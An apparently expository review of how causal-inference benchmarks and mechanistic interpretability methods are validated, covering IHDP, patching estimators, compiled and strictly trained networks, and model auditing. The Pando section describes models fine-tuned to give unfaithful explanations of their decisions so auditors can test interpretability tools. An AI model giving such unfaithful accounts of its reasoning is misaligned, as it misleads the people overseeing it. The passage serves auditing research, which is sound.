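IHDP, a widely used benchmark, had the same weakness for years. It combines the covariates of 747 children from the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial of specialist child care for premature babies, with simulated test scores. Researchers use it to compare estimators of the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the average effect among units with the same covariates. In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) investigated why a neural network called TARNet had an average error of 0.88 in an earlier comparison, against 3.8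 for causal forest, a method based on decision trees.

The planted formulas partly explain the results. Leaving out constants, a child's expected score is exp(x·β) without the treatment and x·β with it, where x·β is a weighted sum of the covariates. Tree-based methods average over similar cases, so they are less accurate at the extremes, where the exponential is steepest and there are few children. TARNet shares layers between the two outcomes, which suits formulas built on the same sum. Causal forest estimates the effect directly, which helps when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. Here it is no simpler, because it is the difference between a straight line and an exponential.

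The scoring added to TARNet's lead because a few extreme versions of the data dominated the average error. The standard deviation of the effect across children ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 over the 100 versions. The forests did better than the networks on versions where the effect varied little. Curth and colleagues then added the exponential to the treated formula as well, which made the effect linear. Almost all the rankings reversed, and causal forest came first throughout.

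The 2016 competition data favour forests instead. On three of the 77 settings, Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, found that forests beat neural networks, and traced this to a step in the simulator's code that turned 27 count variables into yes-or-no variables before generating outcomes. Trees represent such splits naturally. When Curth and van der Schaar supplied the converted variables, the networks' errors fell substantially and the forests' errors did not change.

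### Does a good score transfer?

Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2019), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, tested whether a simulation tailored to a data set can pick the best estimator for it. They used data from a 1970s job-training programme in the United States. The programme had assigned places at random, so they took the experimental result, a gain of $1,794 in earnings, as the true effect. They combined 185 trainees with 7,660 people from a national survey and drew 1,000 samples from this pool. They then compared seven estimators with the experimental result to measure each one's actual bias and variability.

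They also ran two kinds of simulation tailored to each sample. The placebo kind gives some untreated people an imaginary treatment, whose true effect is zero. The structured kind fits a statistical model to the sample and generates new data from it. They compared these simulations with choosing an estimator at random and with a bootstrap, which resamples the original data and treats each estimator's original result as the truth. A second test replaced the trainees with members of the programme's control group, for whom the true effect is zero. A third test used an artificial population without hidden confounding. The table shows the average percentage by which the chosen estimator's bias or mean squared error exceeded that of the best estimator.

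| Test | Criterion | Placebo | Structured | Bootstrap | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | Absolute bias | 3,067 | 3,766 | 1,000 | 1,184 |
| Trainees | Mean squared error | 18 | 16 | 8 | 142 |
| Controls | Absolute bias | 30 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Controls | Mean squared error | 23 | 32 | 17 | 94 |
| Artificial population | Absolute bias | 594 | 670 | 972 | 522 |
| Artificial population | Mean squared error | 260 | 90 | 276 | 683 |

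The first row looks extreme because the best estimator's bias was only $16. In dollars, using the placebo simulation to choose an estimator added about $490 of bias, while choosing at random added about $190. Both kinds of simulation did worse than chance on bias in all three tests. They did much better than chance on mean squared error, which depended mostly on variance, and variance is easier to reproduce. The bootstrap matched or beat them on mean squared error in the first two tests, but the structured simulation was clearly better than the bootstrap in the third.

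Bias is harder to reproduce because it often comes from a mismatch between an estimator and the real data, and the simulation may omit that mismatch. Suppose earnings depend on education differently for trainees than for everyone else. A regression that assumes a single slope for both groups will be biased. The placebo simulation draws both groups from untreated people, who share one slope, so the bias disappears and the regression performs very well in the simulation. In a small simulation of this case, the placebo method picked the better of two estimators 2.3% of the time, and the structured method did so 0.2% of the time.

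This evidence comes mainly from one training programme and two methods for tailoring simulations. Cinelli and colleagues still consider tailored simulations promising and underused. But *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026), a newer study of individual effects, compared 19 estimators on 112 partly simulated data sets and five real ones, and also found that rankings on the simulated data did not carry over to the real data. Real data do not reveal individual effects, so the comparison relied on measures such as the effect among the 20% of people whom an estimator ranks as most likely to benefit. The mismatch shows that a high score on simulated data is weak evidence of success on the measures that companies use in practice. It does not prove that the simulated rankings were wrong, because those measures have flaws of their own.

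Generators learned from real data are not a clear improvement. In the position paper *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) fitted RealCause, one such generator, to 100 versions of the IHDP data. The average effect it generated was off by 0.95 on average and by as much as 9.45. For comparison, the effect in the version used by RealCause's developers was about 4. An estimator that ranked best with one version or random seed could rank among the worst with another.

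### What simulations are good for

Poinsot and colleagues nevertheless defend simulation. They blame how researchers use it, since most papers test a method only on data that satisfy all its assumptions. A simulator also lets researchers break one assumption at a time and see how much worse the method performs, which real data seldom allow.

Researchers can use simulations to explain a failure as well as detect it. Curth and van der Schaar found out why the neural networks performed worse because they could read the simulator's code, change one step and run the comparison again. Karim separated the effect of missing overlap from that of the fitting procedure in the same way. With a real data set, they would have seen the poor results but not what caused them.

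Advani and colleagues suggest using simulations to learn how an estimator responds to features such as sample size, rather than to choose the best estimator. Karim similarly asks experimenters to choose and report the overlap floor, the strength of confounding and the complexity of the outcome formula. A result then takes the form "coverage stayed near 95% as the floor fell from 0.10 to 0.02, with these covariates and this formula", and readers can judge how close those conditions are to their own.

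Karim argues that the asymmetry between refuting and certifying applies to any benchmark, and that projection applies to any benchmark whose correct answer comes from a chosen or fitted formula. The latter would include networks built around a mechanism that suits one interpretability method. A failure refutes a claim only if the claim specifies an estimand and a class of systems, and the test system belongs to that class. The claim "Attribution patching closely approximates activation patching for every component of a language model" is specific enough, and the near-zero correlation between the two methods for the MLPs of GPT-2 Large refutes it. Their close agreement for the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B does not certify attribution patching for the heads of any other model. The claim "Patching finds the important components" does not define importance, so no planted effect could prove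 it wrong.

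## What the true effect of a network component is

A usable definition of importance starts from the fact that researchers can observe both potential outcomes for the same neural network, which they cannot do for a patient. They can run a prompt through a frozen network (one whose weights no longer change), run it again with one activation changed, and compare the two outputs. The fundamental problem of causal inference therefore does not arise.

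### Two runs on the same prompt

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a transformer as a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation that computes each one from others. Once the researcher has chosen the prompt, which is the only outside input, the equations determine every activation and logit. Researchers know all the equations down to the individual weight, can intervene as often as they like, and can read every variable at once. McGrath and colleagues point out that this is nearly the reverse of the usual position in causal inference.

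The researcher therefore does not need to model how treatment was assigned or find a comparison group. The average effect over a set of prompts is the mean of exact individual effects. Statistical uncertainty arises only if the researcher draws conclusions about prompts outside the set.

This exactness holds for logits and probabilities but not for sampled text. Chatbots usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so a second run can produce different words even if the change to the activation had no effect. Reusing the same random noise in both runs solves this only if we also choose a rule for turning noise into tokens, and several rules produce the same probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with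 the highest total.

Suppose a patch raises the probability of "London" from 0.2 to 0.4, lowers "Paris" from 0.6 to 0.4, and leaves "Rome" at 0.2. A simple alternative to Gumbel noise divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths, in alphabetical order, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. "Rome" occupies the segment from 0.8 to 1 before and after the patch, so every run that produced "Rome" would still have done so. With Gumbel noise, one in six of those runs would have produced "London" instead. Both rules give the same probabilities, so no number of samples could show which counterfactual is right. Tabular simulators have the same problem when they pair a unit's two outcomes. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their use of Gumbel noise partly because it has long been used in models of human decisions. An experimenter who needs an exact answer can avoid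 the choice by measuring logits.

### Three targets

Someone can know all of a network's equations without knowing what they mean. McGrath and colleagues note that a network's parameters have no obvious meaning and that the correct unit of analysis is unclear. They intervened on whole layers, though they acknowledge that layers are probably too coarse. Running the network twice measures only one of the three things that "the true effect of a component" can mean.

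| Target | Example | Source of the true answer | Does it need planting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a stated intervention | How far the logit for "Paris" falls when one head gets its activation from another prompt | Two runs of the network | No |
| Role in an algorithm | Whether a component carries the 1 in an addition | A reference mechanism | Yes |
| Effect of a human concept | How much the politeness of a request affects refusal | A mapping from the concept to activations | Yes |

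To specify an intervention fully, a researcher has to name the component, the prompt, the new activation, the measure of output, and what the rest of the network does. The change in output is the total effect if all later components recompute their activations, and the direct effect if they keep their original ones. McGrath and colleagues give a small example in which the output is x plus a backup term. The backup is zero while x has its normal value u, and becomes u when x has any other value. Setting x to zero has a direct effect of exactly −u, because the backup is held at zero, and a total effect of exactly zero, because the backup becomes u. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, measures of direct and total effect disagreed for most layers.

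Knowing a component's exact effect may not settle what role it plays. Imagine a network that adds 27 and 15 to get 42. Replacing one component's activation with its value from 27 + 12 changes the answer to 32, so only the tens digit is wrong. The component might hold the carried 1, which 27 + 12 lacks, or it might hold the last digit of the second number, which a later component uses to work out the carry. Using the activation from 27 + 14 instead would help distinguish these possibilities, because the digit changes but the carry does not. Even so, more than one algorithm may fit all the patching results a researcher has collected. To mark a method's answer right or wrong, the experimenter needs a reference mechanism, which is the algorithm or circuit that a benchmark treats as correct, and can get one by planting it in the network.

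The effect of a concept is also hard to establish, because researchers cannot directly set "politeness" or "honesty" in a network. When adding a vector to the activations makes a model refuse more often, Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence that the vector controls refusal, but object to concluding that the model represents refusal with it, since one vector may combine several concepts. Also, if sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no analysis of those examples can identify which activations belong to sentiment alone. To know a concept's true effect, an experimenter must therefore build into the network both where the concept is represented and how it influences the output. They must also decide what counts as changing the concept while keeping everything else the same, which is rarely obvious for a sentence.

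### Noising and denoising

The potential-outcome notation makes a patching estimand precise. Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. M(a) is the component's activation on the clean prompt, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the output when the network runs on the corrupted prompt but the component has its clean activation. The two standard patching measurements are

noising effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)),

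denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)).

Suppose the output is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". It is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting one head in the clean run lowers the output to 3, so the noising effect is 1. Restoring the same head in the corrupted run raises the output to 2.5, so the denoising effect is 2.5. Both results are correct, and they differ because the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

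The names for these quantities vary. Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect keeps everything else at a′, as denoising does. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* follows a later convention, in which the natural indirect effect keeps everything else at a, as noising does, and the denoising effect is called the pure indirect effect. From here on, "natural indirect effect" means the noising effect, because noising is the more common measurement in current practice.

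### Attribution patching as an estimator

Once we have defined the estimand, we can measure the error of attribution patching without a planted effect, by comparing its estimate with the result of the exact patch.

In the earlier example, the output is min(1, m), where m is a component's activation, so the output levels off once m reaches 1. A patch that moves m from its clean value of 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, a true fall of 1. Attribution patching estimates this fall by multiplying the distance m moves, 2, by a gradient. The gradient is 0 at the clean value, which gives an estimate of 0, and 1 at the patched value, which gives an estimate of 2. Along the path between these values, the gradient is 0 for one half and 1 for the other, so its average is 0.5. Using this average gives an estimate of 1, which equals the true fall.

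Averaging gradients along a path in this way is the idea behind integrated gradients, a method from 2017. It works because a function's total change is the integral of its slope. In practice the average covers only a few points, which reintroduces some error. For instance, with gradients at m = 2, 4/3 and 2/3, the estimate is 0.67.

The path along which gradients are averaged also matters. Matching an exact patch requires moving only the component in question, so each component needs its own series of gradients. A variant that needs less compute moves all components from one prompt's values to the other's together. Suppose the output is min(1, m + b), and that m and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching m alone changes nothing, because b keeps the output at 1. Moving both together and averaging the gradients assigns a fall of 0.5 to each. These two numbers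 add up to the joint effect, but neither equals the effect of a single patch, however many points the average includes, because the variant estimates a different quantity.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the network's curvature. If a patch moves an activation by δ, then

exact effect − attribution estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

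Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. It measures how fast the gradient changes. For an output of m² and a move from 2 to 0, the true change is −4. The gradient at the start is 4, so attribution patching gives 4 × (−2) = −8. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, and the corrected estimate is −4.

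Some earlier corrections accounted only for the curvature at the component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole path from the component to the output was 2 to 66 times larger in three model families, and almost uncorrelated with the local curvature (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. Their method computes the network-wide term with one extra backward pass per component. A multi-step version divides the patch into K smaller steps and corrects each one, which in theory shrinks the remaining error in proportion to 1/K².

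The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. IOI (indirect object identification) is the task of working out which of two people received something.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
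| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run |

The correction worked well on IOI in most models, but on factual recall the error after five steps was between 32% and 64% in the five models tested. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error because the patch moved the activations so far that the curvature at the starting point poorly approximated the curvature along the rest of the path. The five-step version needs as many backward passes as ten-point integrated gradients, and the two tied in seven of nine comparisons at that compute budget. The one-step correction has a clearer speed advantage, taking between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the largest models, compared with Zhang and Wang's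 estimate of about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients.

The paper also proposes a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the attribution estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. In GPT-2, the score identified a serious error in the estimate for one head, which ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

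The theory assumes that the output changes smoothly along the path, but min(1, m) has a kink at m = 1. At m = 2 both the gradient and the second derivative are zero, so the one-step correction adds nothing and the estimate stays at 0. Most components of current transformers are smooth, but a smooth function that flattens out almost as sharply would cause nearly the same failure.

### Correcting with a few exact patches

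Exact patches can also correct the estimates for components that nobody has patched. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that on a single prompt, the errors in many components' estimates have the same sign. They patch a small, representative sample of neurons exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the unmeasured neurons. They use the remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact patches among the 14,336 neurons in a layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went entirely to checking the largest estimates. Exact patches are still subject to rounding error, and when Zhang and colleagues recomputed the outputs at higher precision, the reduction was 10% to 23%.

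The sample of neurons has to be representative. When the median error came from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

A second version of the estimator learns each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the head's estimated average effect on new ones. It reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The earlier measurements were exact, but they favoured heads with large estimates on each prompt, so a head's measured errors may not have been typical of its errors in general. The paper gives this selection bias as a likely cause of the increase.

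### What each kind of evidence supports

Besides reporting the size of an effect, interpretability papers often claim that a layer "encodes" a fact or that some heads are "the circuit" for a task. Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by the three levels of Pearl's causal ladder and argue that evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training.

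| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing activations changes the refusal rate | Changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
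| Counterfactual | An analysis of one successful jailbreak shows which change would have prevented it | This change would have caused a refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching at the level of intervention rather than counterfactuals. They argue that a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the background factors behind the observed run, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. In their view, patching makes the change but lacks the causal model that the other two steps require.

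This conflicts with *The Hydra Effect*, which treats the prompt as the only background factor and the network itself as the causal model. A researcher who knows the prompt and the weights has nothing left to infer, and both stay the same when the network is run again. That argument seems right for the logits on a single prompt, and Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching amounts to a counterfactual. Their caution is more justified for sampled text, where the noise matters, and for average effects, which do not show what would have happened on any particular prompt.

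They also ran a pilot study of how often papers' wording goes beyond their evidence. Language models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, classified 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking. In 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score, the wording could imply a higher level than the method supported. The figure fell to 47.0% when the researchers excused cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Seven language models agreed only moderately on the level of each claim (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the result is no more precise than "about half". The study did not test whether the papers' findings were correct.

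Most of the mismatches were one level apart, typically a patching result described as a mechanism. The study codes words like "computes" and "encodes" as counterfactual claims, but they describe an algorithm or a concept rather than the outcome of one altered run. Reclassifying patching as counterfactual evidence would therefore not justify those words. A researcher could measure the exact effect of patching every component on every available prompt and still not know whether the component in the addition example holds a digit or a carry.

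## Three ways to build a network with a known mechanism

An experimenter who had built the adding network would know which component holds the carried 1. The three ways to build a network with a known mechanism differ in how much the experimenter controls.

| Construction | The experimenter controls | Training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled weights | Every weight | Nothing |
| Training under intervention | How the output responds when a component gets its activation from another input | The weights |
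| Training on behaviour alone | The outputs | The weights and the internal mechanism |

### Compiled weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions mirror the two steps of a transformer layer. An elementwise instruction computes something at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate instruction chooses some positions and averages a value over them, as an attention head does.

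Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program has three lines.

| Program line | Component | Result on the input x a c x |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | First MLP | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Second attention step, choice of positions | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones |
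| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Second attention step, output | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
3. Translate each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head, using hand-built templates.
4. Assign these components to layers, so that each comes after the ones whose results it needs.
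5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

Here the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Each layer must contain an attention step followed by an MLP, so the compiler adds a no-op attention step at the beginning and a no-op MLP at the end.

The true effects follow from the program. On the input x a c x, the last output is 1/2. Suppose a researcher replaces the first MLP's activation at the first position with its activation from the input a a c x. This changes `is_x` there from 1 to 0, and the last output falls to 1/4, so the noising effect is 1/4. It would be 1/4 whatever the other three tokens were, because this program has no interactions between positions. The first attention step and the last MLP have a noising effect of zero on every input. A method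 meant to measure noising effects is wrong if it gives either of them a high score.

Because the compiler sets every weight, the experimenter can work out the effect of any intervention and knows what each dimension means. But compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret. Researchers think trained networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. In a compiled network, each variable has its own dimensions, and most weights and activations are zero, which favours methods that examine one dimension at a time. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, though they add that a good method could fail there if it relies on properties that only trained networks have. RASP is also limited to all-or-nothing attention and definite answers, whereas language models produce probabilities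 for the next token.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the other weights and trained a projection to reproduce both the final output and the output of every layer. The "x" program worked almost as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled model had stored each token's target position as a row of zeros with a single 1, while the compressed model seemed to store it as one number. Even this restricted training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly how the model worked.

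### Training under intervention

To keep the mechanism in place during training, an experimenter can train the network on its response to patching as well as on its answers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced this method, called interchange intervention training, to give networks a useful structure for tasks in vision, navigation and language. The experimenter writes a program and assigns each of its variables, V, to a component of the network, M. In each training step, the program and the network both process a base input b, but V and M take the values they would have on a source input s. The loss penalizes any difference between the two outputs:

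L = Σ loss[program(b, V ← V(s)), network(b, M ← M(s))].

Replacing M in this way is activation patching, and the program supplies the correct answer for the patched network.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a network has the right answers but the wrong mechanism. The task is logical AND, with inputs x₁ and x₂ that are each 0 or 1. The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

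and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is correct on all four inputs. The program stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, and the experimenter assigns these variables to h₁ and h₂. Now let the base input be (0, 1) and take h₁ from the source input (1, 0). Both of the program's variables are then 1, so its answer is "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so its answer is "false". Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 give a wrong answer, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. A single training update raised it to 100% without changing any of the network's four ordinary answers.

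If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, patching M always has the effect that the program predicts for V. But a zero loss does not show whether patching a component with no assigned variable would change the output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the program 3x + 2. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of three components: A = 3x + 2, which the experimenter has assigned to the program's variable, B = x and C = −x. B and C cancel, so the network's output matches the program's, even when A takes its value from another input, and the loss is zero. Yet if B alone takes its value from an input s, the output changes by s − x. A method that reported B as important would be right about the network but would be scored as wrong against the answer key.

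Gupta and colleagues' strict version adds a second loss for such components. If K is a component with no assigned variable and y(b) is the correct output for b, the extra term is

L_strict = Σ loss[y(b), network(b, K ← K(s))].

This penalizes any effect of swapping B or C. K can still add a constant to the output, because swapping a constant changes nothing. A third term trains the network to answer correctly when nothing is patched.

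If two components can perform the same function, swapping one at a time would miss both, because the other could still perform it. For most of their later models, Gupta and colleagues therefore gave each unassigned component a 50% chance of selection and swapped all the selected ones together.

### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of them, and the programs for another 59 came from an existing collection, TracrBench. The remaining model implements a simplified version of the circuit reported in GPT-2 for indirect object identification (IOI).

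The original evaluation covered 16 of the program-based models and the IOI model. The tasks included Tracr's task of computing the fraction of "x" tokens, removing consecutive duplicates, detecting spam keywords and reversing words. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, more than the programs need, so some heads should have no role. The 16 models were trained until every swap in the validation data gave the right output.

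In the strictly trained networks, swapping a single component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs on any task, and almost none on most tasks. In networks trained without the strict term, some components outside the circuit had large effects. But the strictly trained networks did less well under interventions not used in training. Setting one outside component to zero changed up to 43% of outputs on the "x" task, and up to 100% on a task about brackets. When all the outside components were replaced with their average activations, no output on the "x" task was within 0.05 of the correct fraction, although 84% were within 0.25. Such interventions may put a network into states that never occur normally. Strict training thus guarantees only the response to interchange interventions on inputs like those in training, so there is some doubt about whether the network really runs the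 program.

Strict models resemble ordinary networks more closely than compiled models do. On the "x" task, Gupta and colleagues found that the distribution of weights diverged from that of a normally trained network by 0.16 for the strict model and 6.87 for the compiled one, where 0 means identical distributions. They also removed the components that one discovery method rejected at several thresholds, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracy of normally trained networks correlated more strongly with that of strict models (0.80) than with that of compiled models (0.57).

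That discovery method was ACDC, one of five that Gupta and colleagues then tested on the 16 models. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. The last column gives the chance that ACDC's score on a random task is higher than the other method's score on a random task, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method | How it works | ACDC's advantage |
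|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Patches connections one by one, from the output backwards, and removes those with little effect | – |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Applies attribution patching to connections | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Learns which components to keep by gradient descent | 0.74 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | Averages the gradient over ten points | 0.56 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to keep by gradient descent | 0.54 |

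ACDC clearly outperformed plain attribution patching, whereas *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reported the opposite. ACDC did not differ significantly from attribution patching with integrated gradients.

The way these networks were built may have helped ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained them to perfect accuracy under swaps. They suggest the small gradients as one reason plain attribution patching did poorly. ACDC also measures how the network responds to patching, and the training had shaped that response. Karim found a similar advantage for estimators whose model has the same form as the planted formula. The scores are good evidence that ACDC can find a circuit planted by strict training, but weaker evidence that it would beat attribution patching on an ordinary network.

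The alternative is to use circuits that people have found by hand, whose accuracy nobody can check. In GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the published IOI circuit affected the output more than some components inside it. Patching the first MLP changed 99.9% of answers, yet it is not part of that circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained their own IOI model for MIB with the strict method, which took 70 hours on one H100 GPU. Because they know its true circuit, they can calculate what share of a method's reported connections belong to it and what share of its connections the method finds. Faithfulness shows neither, and even on InterpBench it sometimes favours the worse of two circuits of equal size, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*

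Strict training does not always succeed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to the benchmark. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left 8. The remaining tasks may therefore be those easiest for a small transformer to learn in the prescribed form.

Several newer discovery methods get similar scores on InterpBench, so the benchmark may no longer separate the best ones. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), CircuitLasso made as many errors as EAP with integrated gradients on 11 of 16 tasks and differed by at most one connection on the rest. CircuitLasso averaged 0.44 false connections and 1.90 missed ones per task, compared with 0.54 and 1.65 for EAP with integrated gradients.

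A method can find the right components without showing what they do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of the InterpBench models to test whether a language-model agent can work out what each component does. They labelled each of the 163 components in the circuits with one of five roles, such as "aggregator" for a head that averages values over positions, and wrote a short description of its function. The agent gets the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, runs its own patching experiments, and has to work out the roles and descriptions itself.

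With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent chose the right role for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always answering with the most common role. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it correctly described the whole task 83% of the time, but its descriptions of individual components averaged only 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses, and their errors came more often from testing those hypotheses. The circuits average only 1.94 components each, so the test requires little explanation of how large numbers of components work together.

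### Training on behaviour alone

The least controlled way to build such a network is to train it to follow a rule and let gradient descent determine the mechanism. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions according to a rule. In one of their three scenarios, the model reads a description of a car and answers whether to buy it. The description has ten fields: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price.

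For each model, a program draws a random decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. A tree with two fields might work like this:

- If the car is new, buy it if it costs less than $52,500.
- If it is used, buy it if it costs more than $52,500.

The rule need not be sensible. The other eight fields don't affect the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples in varied wording and kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of new cases.

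An auditor who wants to know such a model's rule could simply ask for it. If the model answers truthfully, an auditor who also has an interpretability tool may do well because of the answer and not because of the tool. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. To control it, they trained the models in three ways:

| Condition | Training | Possible explanation for buying a new, black $30,000 car with 400 horsepower |
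|---|---|---|
| None | Decisions only | Empty or invented |
| Faithful | Decisions with true reasons | It is new and costs less than $52,500 |
| Unfaithful | Correct decisions with reasons from a different rule | It is black and has more than 350 horsepower |

The unfaithful explanations come from a second random tree that shares no fields with the real one.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the examples the auditor has seen, E the model's explanation, X a new car, Y the model's decision about it, and W the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

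gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, E, X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, E, X) measures how much information W adds about the decision beyond D, E and X. If it is zero, the gain is also zero. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) per decision.

In the experiment, every auditor got the model's decisions on the same ten random examples. GPT-5.1 used these and the output of at most one tool to propose a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other cases. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that the auditors predicted correctly.

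| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree search (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed RelP as a replacement for the gradient. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Circuit tracing maps how features affect one another and the output.

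When the explanations were faithful, reading them worked best. In the other two conditions, the two gradient-based methods added 3 to 5 points, and the other tools added almost nothing. The gradient-based methods helped more when there were fewer examples. With three, RelP scored about 10 points higher than using the examples alone. Gradients were most useful for finding which fields matter. Without explanations, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the right fields, which penalizes both false and missed fields, from 61.6 to 78.4. Knowing the fields is not enough, though, because ten examples seldom determine the numerical thresholds. With four-field trees, all the auditors scored between 57% and 61%.

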